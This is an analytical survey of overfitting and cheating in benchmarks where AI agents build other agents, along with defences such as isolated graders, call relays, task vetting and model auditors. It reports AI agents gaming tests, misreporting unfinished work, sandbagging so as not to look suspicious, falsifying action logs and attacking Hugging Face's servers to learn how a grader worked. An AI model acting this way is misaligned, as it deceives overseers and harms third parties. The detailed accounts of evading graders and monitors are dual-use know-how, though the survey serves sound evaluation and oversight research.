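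The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst had checked 10,000 attributes on the holdout set and then used the same set to score their combination. By the formula above, a fixed list would have to contain more than 10¹⁰⁰ classifiers for an error that large to be likely.

### What the remedies hide from the searcher

Dwork and colleagues and Blum and Hardt both protect the test by limiting what the searcher learns from it.

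In the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, the searcher can see all of the training set but can reach the holdout set only through an algorithm. If a program's scores on the two sets are close, the algorithm returns the training score, so the searcher learns only that they agree. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

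Suppose the searcher asks *m* questions and fewer than *B* of them concern programs that overfit the training set. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth if

n ≥ C · (ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

where *C* is a constant. Because *m* appears only inside logarithms, the searcher can ask a huge number of questions as long as few programs overfit. In the coin-flip experiment, this method kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the truth.

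The Ladder, named after its one-way climb, is simpler. It announces a new score only if a program beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score. Otherwise it repeats the old best. The searcher never learns how badly a failed version did, or whether it was slightly better. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so only a limited number of improvements can clear the margin, which greatly reduces the number of paths the search can take. With a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score is at most of the order

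(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions now has only a logarithmic effect, but this assumes a single searcher. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds *M* accounts, the test data needed grows in proportion to *M*. Meta-agents that pool their results would probably cause the same problem.

Typical agent-building tests are too small for these guarantees to be of much use. For 20 submissions and 36 tasks, the Ladder's error bound is about 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, even without its constant factor.

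The bounds also describe the worst case, and ordinary research often overfits much less. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude-based agents developed machine-learning models on eight datasets, most with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. When the agents saw only scores, their validation and held-out results stayed close throughout. A version of the Ladder that revealed only whether a model beat the previous best worked at least as well as showing full scores.

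They suggest that successful strategies are simple, so they contain little information about the particular validation set. To test this, they gave fresh agents a description of each strategy in at most 32 tokens, without access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

This protection disappeared when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result.

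### How much harness searches overfit

In HarnessOpt-Bench, 115 of 162 final programs had test scores below the best validation score from their search. If the two sets were equally hard and selection had no effect, we would expect about half, or 81.

Selection could easily produce such a gap. With 36 validation tasks, as on Terminal-Bench, a budget for four full tests is enough to compare four agents. If each had a true score of 0.40 and their errors were independent, the best of the four would score about 0.48 in validation.

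The other explanation that Ursekar and colleagues leave open is that the test set is harder. All runs on a benchmark share the same two sets, so a harder test set would lower dozens of results at once. Running an unchanged harness on both sets would help separate the explanations. Its scores involve no selection, so any consistent gap between them must come from the tasks.

*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) compares validation and held-out scores for harnesses that answer questions about videos. Hand-written harnesses had no gap between the two scores, but harnesses produced by search did. The gap averaged 2.0 points when the meta-agent could not see the question text, 2.9 points when it saw records of the runs, and 3.2 points when it could also see images or video. When meta-agents could see the text, they also copied phrases from validation questions into their code more often than chance would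 predict. Records that help a meta-agent find faults can therefore also lead it to overfit.

Other searches overstate their results less. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports small or negative gaps throughout, and the gains carried over to types of task the search had not used for tuning. Its optimiser also left the harness unchanged when it found nothing worth adding, which makes it less likely that a lucky score is mistaken for an improvement.

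*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined 16 settings of Meta-Harness and found that choosing the final version by its score on a separate validation set improved held-out results in some settings but did not reliably prevent overfitting.

A good held-out score can still mislead if all the sets share the same quirk. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, gains were large on both the search and test sets. According to the analysis, they came partly from benchmark-specific knowledge that a stronger meta-agent had written into the harness. A test set from the same benchmark cannot reveal this, because the knowledge works there too.

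A noisy validation score can also cause a search to discard the best solution it found. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, in which agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final submission by test score. Some of that difference is luck, because choosing the highest test score also favors submissions that happened to do well on the test.

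### When the true score starts to fall

When the best of twenty equally good agents is chosen by score, luck makes the reported score too high, but the choice doesn't make any agent worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a more damaging effect, in which optimizing too hard for a substitute score can lower the true one.

They studied reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer. Developers use these predictions to train language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the "gold" score. They then trained smaller reward models on its outputs, optimised a language model's answers against a smaller model, and measured how the gold score changed.

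At first both scores rose. Later the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α describes the initial gain and β the later damage. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β.

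Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. Training them on more data also helped. Using a larger language model to produce the answers barely changed where the peak occurred.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause of this fall is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. The kind of random error in the twenty-agent example can't explain the fall, because under the normal distribution used above, a higher measured score always means a higher expected true score, even if most of the lead is luck.

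*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted those results, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for the effect of more preference data. A developer would need one to work out how much data to collect.

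Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of the same problem, in which the substitute is the score on a finite set of examples. The AgentSWE run with keyword-based plans fits, since its visible score rose while its score on unseen cases fell. But one run gives only a start and an end point. To find where the true score peaks, researchers would have to test every intermediate version on unseen tasks and hide the results from the meta-agent.

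## Why do some models attack the scoring instead of doing the task?

Luck and repeated testing can inflate a score even when nobody breaks a rule, but some models have attacked the scoring itself. They have taken protected answers, and in one case hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers, mostly to find out how a grader worked. Models don't do this in most runs, so an explanation also has to account for why they usually don't cheat.

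### How often models break the rules

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, an auditing agent checked all 117 runs and flagged five for cheating. Lu and colleagues report that the benchmark's defences stopped every attempt, so none of the five runs gained a higher test score by cheating. At least three of the flagged runs came from GPT-5.3-Codex, which did 15 runs, and at least one came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. None came from an open-weight model.

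Those three GPT-5.3-Codex runs scored 0.017 on AIME, 0.060 on SWE-Bench and 0.135 on Terminal-Bench, each the model's worst result in that domain. The model may have cheated because its honest attempts were failing, or cheating may have used up time it needed for honest work. Gemini's flagged run on SWE-Bench scored 0.468, about the same as its best clean run there (0.464).

Lu and colleagues describe in detail one attack in the science domain, in which GPT-5.3-Codex extracted all 591 development questions and their answers. The held-out test questions come from a different benchmark, so a program that had memorised these answers would have gained nothing on the test. The attack happened while Lu and colleagues were still developing their own benchmark, so it may not be one of the five flagged runs.

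Models broke the rules more often in a related benchmark. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents ten hours and one graphics card to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. Here the agents change the model's weights, not the harness around it. The rules forbid training on the benchmark's test questions or submitting a different model. In one batch of agents, a language model judge flagged 23 violations. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

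In one crude violation, MiniMax M2.5 put all 448 questions of a science benchmark into its training data ten times and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training examples and in one case renamed the functions, apparently to disguise them. But not every violation is deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a public dataset whose "train" section contains the test questions, and it often seems not to have noticed.

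The opportunity to cheat probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks. The Meta-Agent Challenge keeps its answers in a separate container. Agents in PostTrainBench can search the internet, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that they also get a file that scores their model on the test set. A model with a low cheating rate may therefore be honest, or it may just not have found a way to cheat.

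### When the honest route is blocked

Lu and colleagues needed examples of cheating to test whether their auditing agent could recognise it. They first asked models to find and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation, but the models almost always refused. The researchers then ran eight trials of the ordinary task without a valid key for the target model, so the program that the meta-agent built could not call the model it depended on. The meta-agent broke the rules in seven trials and handed in a valid program in the eighth.

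Lu and colleagues attribute this to the extreme optimisation pressure that the missing key created. The gap between seven violations in eight trials and five in 117 is much too large to be luck, so the missing key must matter. But besides adding pressure by making the means scarce, it also makes the task almost impossible to do honestly. The meta-agents may have broken the rules because they were pushed hard for a high score, or because nothing they were allowed to do would work.

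Researchers could try to separate these causes by reducing the number of permitted model calls in steps, while keeping the task feasible, and seeing whether violations rise gradually. They could also tell some meta-agents that an honest report of failure is acceptable. Lu and colleagues did not vary the pressure in this way.

The seven violations were not necessarily attacks on the scoring either. The rules also forbid using other models or other people's keys, and Lu and colleagues don't break the violations down by type. A meta-agent without a working key may simply have looked for another way to call a model, which would break the rules but is quite different from stealing answers.

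Training also helps explain the contrast with the refusals. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a direct request to attack the evaluation is easy to recognise as one. The trials without a key contained no such request, so the refusals are a poor guide to what the same models do when they get stuck.

A similar situation arose by accident, on a much larger scale, in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

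OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text, called the flag, as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task. While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents discovered that they could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store.

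About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private records and code. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, although OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

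The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn about the scoring. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had concluded from reading the ExploitGym paper that a grader would also check how they obtained it and would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would show how the grader worked, so that they could make their flags look legitimate.

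METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. About 60 mainly sought information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

Many agents also worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions to get past the grader. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, and all of these entries were small-scale tests. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include the check that the agents were trying to get past, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

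METR concludes that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. The trials without a key fit this conclusion, but other factors also contributed. Some agents had enough budget to run for days, and thousands ran at the same time. Once the message board existed, agents also gave each other assignments. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on it around the start of the attack soon joined in. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to cooperate in certain situations, which may have made them more willing to follow such assignments.

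The task probably mattered too. An agent told to break into one program is already closer to attacking a company than an agent told to write a maths solver. The incident therefore doesn't show how often a meta-agent would do something similar.

### A score that leaves room for shortcuts

A model can game a score only if the score can rise while the real result gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call any way of behaving a policy, π. Let J_true(π) be its expected value by the measure that people really care about, and J_proxy(π) its expected score on a substitute measure, the proxy. Within a given set of policies, the proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

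J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real result worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every possible policy, including random ones, a proxy avoids this problem only in trivial cases or when it ranks all policies exactly as the true measure does. Nearly every benchmark is therefore hackable in principle. In practice, whether a model hacks one depends on which policies it can find and which it uses.

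Even careful tests can leave such a gap. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, rebuild an interactive data table as a library whose parts other programmers could use in their own applications. The researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour. A library shows nothing on screen by itself, so the tests ran on a small demonstration app that was meant to use the library.

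In 6 of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The agents without access wrote real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the 11 runs where an agent used the tests, its work passed 221 or 222.

But in seven of these 11 runs, at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, worked only because the agent had written it into the demonstration app. The library's own version was missing or never used. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced the unused library code with code that does nothing, and the test results for those functions did not change. When they did the same to a library that the app did use, 12 of 29 tests failed. One run had no library, although the agent's final report listed sorting, selection and resizing as finished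 parts of the library.

Two of these runs satisfy the definition of hackability. One Claude run without access to the tests passed 189 of them and produced a usable library. The GPT-5.5 run passed 221 but produced no library, so it scored higher but is worth less to a customer who needs one.

Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the agents could not read the tests and a correct library would have passed all of them. They also distinguish it from reward hacking, a term they use only when the measure itself is faulty. But in the broader sense of the term, these runs count as reward hacking regardless of what the agents intended.

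Hackable tests alone don't explain why a model takes a shortcut, because all the agents in this experiment faced the same tests and they behaved differently. When the instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal, Claude used its library properly in all three runs, while GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in both runs in which it used the tests. With looser instructions, Claude bypassed part of its library in two of three runs and GPT-5.5 did so in all three. Three runs per setting are too few for precise rates, but the model clearly mattered, and the wording may have mattered too.

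### Literal instructions, desperation or skill?

A model told to maximise a score may do so without recognising limits that a person would take for granted. Early versions of PostTrainBench support this explanation. When the instructions were simpler, one agent changed the evaluation code to raise its scores, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the one provided. Rank and colleagues then wrote more explicit instructions and added the judge. They also gave agents a key to OpenAI's models for grading only, but some agents used it to generate training data. An explicit ban made this much less common.

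Some agents broke rules they clearly knew, and literal reading can't explain those violations. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this rule extensively while they looked for ways around it. In PostTrainBench, all agents showed they understood the ban on test data, but Claude Opus 4.6 still disguised the problems it had copied.

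A model can also lose track of a rule. About two and a half hours into one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate data. Around hour seven, after several failed training attempts, it did so anyway, without mentioning the ban again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context by then, although from the outside this looks the same as deliberate defiance.

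Rank and colleagues argue that cheating comes from greater skill at finding loopholes, not from desperation. They note that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score (23.2%) and the most violations. It also worked out which test questions the model it had trained was failing and wrote training data to match them, which a weaker agent might not manage.

But the evidence that better models cheat more is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score (21.6%) and no violations. Claude Opus 4.6 also did three times as many runs as Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5, so comparing violation counts rather than rates makes it look worse. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, most flagged runs came from GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the weaker agent builders.

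In some cases, models do seem to cheat because their honest attempts failed. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model and wrote in a code comment that all its attempts at training had produced garbage. A model's skill may therefore affect how it cheats more than whether it cheats.

Rank and colleagues also noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rules when training SmolLM3, one of the four small models. They suggest that agents may cheat selectively, depending on how easy a model seems to train. The pattern could also be chance. If 12 violations were spread at random across four models, at least one model would have no violations about one time in eight.

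### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

The way developers train models may encourage them to attack the scoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

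Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour *f* and the developer opposes it. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour:

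gap = R(grader wants *f*, developer opposes it) − R(developer wants *f*, grader opposes it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties, because models otherwise tend to treat everyone as wanting the same thing. The prompt doesn't state the grader's preference, because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. An early version broke the promise in 40% of attempts if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and in 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage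 points.

The late version also followed the grader's preference more often on neutral questions of coding style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, though the size of the trend varied between tests. A separate experiment compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that had learned to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and the copy by 86.

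These are unreleased versions of an older model, and the results cover only certain coding tasks, but newer models may behave similarly. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

Training may have this effect because working out what the grader rewards helps with many kinds of task, while a habit suited to one kind is of little use elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further training to make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The o3 results are compatible with that model but don't test it, because they show the effect of longer training, not of more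 varied training.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also provides direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to tamper with a score. In its controlled experiments, language models learned shortcuts that included changing a score field they could edit. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, and in those cases a developer who checked only ordinary performance would have missed the shortcuts.

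The Hugging Face incident partly fits this explanation. The agents kept acting on what they believed about the grader, even though the belief was false. An agent that cared only about the intended task would have reported that the task was impossible. But METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and some of it does not fit the explanation well. Several agents risked failing their own tasks, or gave up on them, to collect information for the others. Some of these agents expected to fail anyway, but one would still not expect this from a model that pursues only its own score.

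### Does the evidence show misaligned intent?

Lu and colleagues write that the flagged runs document the agents' "adversarial intent". "Intent" here can mean that an agent knowingly breaks a rule to reach a goal, or that it has a lasting aim that conflicts with what its developers want. The first is much easier to show.

The Hugging Face incident provides good evidence of the first kind. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Many wrote in their reasoning that it was out of scope, and one of these then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Højmark and colleagues report another case, from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which the model had gained access to protected answers and deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It is hard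 to describe such behaviour without mentioning a plan to avoid discovery.

The evidence for a lasting hostile aim is much weaker. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were mostly trying to pass a test. They often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. A few held back for ethical reasons. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. But these concerns seldom changed what the agents did. Only three to six of them considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

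The records are limited evidence of intent. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. OpenAI found that o3's reasoning about tests could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an evaluation. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so METR's account may be too charitable.

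In other cases, the behaviour alone does not settle the question. GPT-5.3-Codex is unlikely to have extracted 591 answers by accident, because doing so takes sustained effort, but its actions don't show why it did it. Ma and colleagues considered both dishonesty and incompetence as explanations for the missing libraries. The agents' notes about matching the tests suggest dishonesty, but their confident descriptions of libraries that did not exist suggest that they had missed the problem. A search that keeps high-scoring changes is enough to explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the marks that exposed invented results.

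So "misaligned behaviour" fairly describes most of these cases, and the Hugging Face agents knowingly broke their rules. None of this shows that the models have a stable goal of working against people.

Experiments disagree on whether a model that cheats on tests will also misbehave elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models read documents planted by the researchers, were trained in real coding environments, and went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Preventing the reward hacking stopped this, as did more varied safety training. In the newer study, reinforcement learning alone produced reward hacking without such severe misbehaviour.

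## How can a test of agent building be protected from cheating?

The easiest safeguard is to add a rule against cheating to the instructions, but some models ignore it. *BAITBENCH* plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Across seven agents, the average cheating rate was 60% with the basic prompt and 54% with an added rule. GPT-5.4's rate dropped from 62% to 38%, but no other agent's fell by more than 9 points. Prohibiting cheating worked better in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), where agents rarely cheated on research tasks when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

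A rule against cheating works for some models but not others, so benchmark designers also put technical limits on the meta-agent and check the record of each run afterwards.

### Keeping the answers somewhere else

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues keep all the answers in an evaluation container, an isolated environment with its own file system. A meta-agent therefore can't find the answers by searching the files in its own container.

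This did not stop GPT-5.3-Codex from extracting 591 development answers while Lu and colleagues were still building the benchmark. Separate containers also cannot protect answers that exist elsewhere. All five domains reuse published benchmarks, so the target model may have seen some of the test problems in training.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much cheating each kind of isolation would prevent. It examined 419 episodes of cheating, confirmed by human reviewers in runs on three benchmarks, to determine which ones each measure would have made impossible. Running the grader in a separate environment helped most. For each of four types of weakness, including exposed answers and grading files that an agent can change, it protected 82–95% of the affected tasks. Hiding the grader's files until grading begins provided most of the same protection against exposed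 answers. These estimates assume that an agent gives up when its method of cheating is blocked, but a real agent might look for another one.

Blocking the network would have helped with only 2% of the tasks, because most of the cheating used what was already in the sandbox. Blocking matters more when solutions are online. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, now runs its coding tests fully offline, but in its cybersecurity tests agents can install software packages and visit approved sites. Cutting off the internet also prevents honest uses, such as reading documentation. In PostTrainBench, where agents have to find their own training data, Rank and colleagues leave the internet open and rely on a model judge to enforce the rules.

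### Controlling model calls and budgets

A meta-agent could also cheat by using a stronger model than the one the researchers chose. Lu and colleagues therefore send all permitted model calls through a relay in the evaluation container. The relay enforces the limits and keeps a log. A script also scans the meta-agent's Python files for connections to other services.

Ursekar and colleagues use a similar relay in HarnessOpt-Bench. The relay allows calls only to approved models and measures how much the meta-agent and the agents it builds use them. The keys to the commercial model services and the code that enforces the budget are outside the meta-agent's sandbox, so the meta-agent doesn't need to be trusted with either. In PostTrainBench, by contrast, agents had a working key meant only for grading, and some used it for other purposes.

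These controls also exclude some honest designs. For example, the Meta-Agent Challenge's maths instructions ban all local models, including a small one that an engineer might add to sort search results.

Budgets limit brute-force searching as well as spending. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the median meta-agent made 8 of its 200 permitted calls to the evaluation service but used 83% of the cases it was allowed to run. In 101 of 180 runs, meta-agents used up the allowance for at least one set of cases. The limit on cases therefore restricted them more than the limit on calls, and it also kept honest meta-agents from repeating noisy tests.

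### Limiting what the meta-agent learns

HarnessOpt-Bench reveals less about a set of tasks the closer that set is to the final score. The meta-agent gets full details on the development cases, only a total on the validation set, and nothing on the test set. It can't easily write special code for the validation cases its program failed because it doesn't know which ones they are.

This protection makes faults slower to diagnose. When the validation score drops, the meta-agent has to guess the cause or look for a similar fault among the development cases, and Terminal-Bench has only 17 of those.

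A meta-agent can still adapt to a set of tasks by watching how its total score changes. Ursekar and colleagues call their benchmark "hack-resistant, not hackproof" and warn that repeated feedback may reward strategies that suit one fixed evaluation. They suggest varying the cases, tools and grader slightly from run to run. That would make such strategies less useful, but meta-agents would be harder to compare because each would face a slightly different test.

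RSI Bench, a new set of 45 AI research tasks from Scale AI, lets agents run the validation script as often as they like within their time limit (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). It uses a hidden test to catch solutions that work only on the validation data.

### Opening the test set only for grading

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, running a program on the test problems requires a secret code. The system puts this code into the meta-agent's container only after development has ended, so the meta-agent can't use runs on the test problems to improve its program.

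RSI Bench copies only the submission into a clean environment for grading, leaving behind any other changes the agent made to its workspace. This can also penalize an agent that did not cheat. If its program mistakenly depends on a file outside the submission, the program will fail during grading, and an invalid submission scores 0.

Even a clean environment has to run code that the meta-agent wrote, so HarnessOpt-Bench gives each version of a built agent its own temporary sandbox with few privileges. The sandbox limits what the code can reach, but it doesn't ensure that the grader scores the result correctly.

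### Checking each task before release

Zheng and colleagues found two weaknesses that no form of isolation reduced. Some graders give credit when something goes wrong during grading, and some accept work that doesn't do what the task intended. The data-table tests that passed programs without a usable library had the second weakness. Only a better task or grader can fix these problems.

RSI Bench looks for them before it accepts a task. Researchers submitted hundreds of proposals, and the 45 accepted so far passed eight checks:

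1. **Proposal review.** The task must leave room for improvement, have a realistic budget and state what has to carry over from validation to the hidden test.
2. **Static checks.** Software runs 26 checks on the format, and a model reviews the task against 43 criteria, 25 of which are mandatory.
3. **No-op check.** A submission that changes nothing must come back as invalid.
4. **Baseline calibration.** The researchers rerun the baseline on the hidden test to measure its average score and how much it varies.
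5. **Anti-cheat trials.** The researchers have agents attack the grader, then repair every weakness that this exposes.
6. **Agent trials.** Four leading agents attempt the task three times each with the real budget.
7. **Trajectory review.** A model reads the record of every trial for rule-breaking before the score counts.
8. **Human review.** Two Scale AI researchers check that the task is clear, still hard, and able to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

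The no-op check is an easy way to find a grader that gives credit by default. Anti-cheat trials can find more kinds of flaws, but their value depends on how hard the agents try to cheat. When Lu and colleagues openly asked models to attack their evaluation, the models almost always refused, and a trial in which the model refuses doesn't test the grader.

Checking tasks this thoroughly is expensive. The agent trials alone can take 144 GPU-hours per task, with 12 attempts of up to 12 GPU-hours each. Rank and colleagues put the price of the same type of GPU at $2.50 to $3 per hour, so the trials cost up to about $430 per task before model fees. A task that changes after review has to be checked again.

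### Reading the record of a run

Technical barriers can prevent an attempt to cheat from succeeding, but the researchers may still not know that it happened. Some rules, such as PostTrainBench's ban on training with test questions, also need a reviewer because no barrier enforces them.

Records of research runs are often far too long for people to read in full. Li and colleagues built HackBench to measure how well models can find cheating in them. It has records of 169 runs that contain cheating. In 41 the cheating occurred naturally, and in the other 128 the researchers had a model insert it into the record of a real run. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one.

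Claude Opus 5 did best at picking out these commands. On average, it found 73% of them, and 70% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69%, but only 55% of its flags were correct. These figures may understate how useful a reviewer would be, because finding the exact command is harder than noticing that a run contains cheating. They also don't measure how often a reviewer would accuse an honest agent, because every record in HackBench contains cheating.

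Zheng and colleagues tested that as well, using 84 honest runs and 60 that replayed known cheating. A model that saw only the task, the agent's record and the result was right 36% of the time. Their system also uses logs from outside the agent's environment, which show what reached the grader and where the score came from. It classified 126 of the 144 runs and got 121 of those right (96%). Counting the undecided runs as failures lowers its accuracy to 84%. It missed the cheating in two runs and flagged three honest runs as cheating. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run.

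CAISI combines several models' verdicts on whether an agent cheated and has people check the flagged records. It found that reviewers were more reliable when they were told the intended solution, because they stopped mistaking legitimate methods for shortcuts. Giving the agents clearer rules also reduced false accusations.

For programming tasks, *EvilGenie* (2025) suggests running hidden tests first to reduce the number of runs that a model judge has to read. This saves money but misses some cheating. A reviewer should also check failed runs, because some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests.

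### How reliable is the Meta-Agent Challenge's auditor?

Lu and colleagues audit each run with Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code. After the run, the auditor reads the meta-agent's code, the record of its work, the evaluation logs and the score. It checks for eight kinds of cheating, including hard-coded answers, unauthorised models and changes to the grader. It then judges the run clean, suspicious or cheating, and gives evidence.

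To validate the auditor, Lu and colleagues compared its verdicts with a human's on the eight trials without a valid key. The two agreed on all eight. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement runs up to 100%, and with no disagreements in *n* trials its lower end is

p = 0.025^(1/n) = 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.63

An auditor that agrees with people only 63% of the time would still match them on all eight trials about once in 40 attempts. To show at least 95% agreement by the same standard, the auditor would need to match a human on 72 out of 72 trials.

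The mix of trials is a bigger problem than their number. Seven of the eight contained violations, so an auditor that called every run cheating would have scored seven out of eight. Only one trial tested the auditor on an honest run, and the confidence interval for one success in one trial starts at 2.5%.

The main experiment provides better evidence on this point. The auditor flagged five of 117 ordinary runs, so it wrongly flagged at most about 4% of them. But even a low rate of false accusations matters when cheating is rare. In Zheng and colleagues' test, three of the 84 honest runs (3.6%) were wrongly flagged. If five of the 117 runs had involved cheating, an auditor that caught all five and wrongly flagged honest runs at that same rate would flag nine runs, four of them honest.

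The eight trials also provide little evidence of how many violations the auditor misses. It caught all seven violations, but that result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 59%, which would mean that eight or nine of the 117 runs broke the rules instead of five. The real rate could be even lower, because Lu and colleagues chose these trials to provoke cheating. A meta-agent without a key may have to break the rules quite openly to get a working program, while one in an ordinary run can mix a small violation into hours of honest work.

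A fairer test would have people judge a random sample of ordinary runs without seeing the auditor's verdicts. A second auditor from another developer would also help, because the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, was also tested and audited its own runs. At least four of the five flags were against models from OpenAI and Google. That doesn't show bias, but there is no way to check for bias with only one auditor.

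### Should a failed attempt change the score?

Lu and colleagues decided to keep the flagged runs in their averages, even though they warned in their maths instructions that breaking the restrictions would lead to "immediate disqualification".

Other benchmarks are stricter. PostTrainBench gives a run flagged for cheating the score of the untrained model. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, a trial with reward hacking scores 0, and the organisers remove submissions that cheat. If runs often break the rules, CAISI suggests marking those runs as failures.

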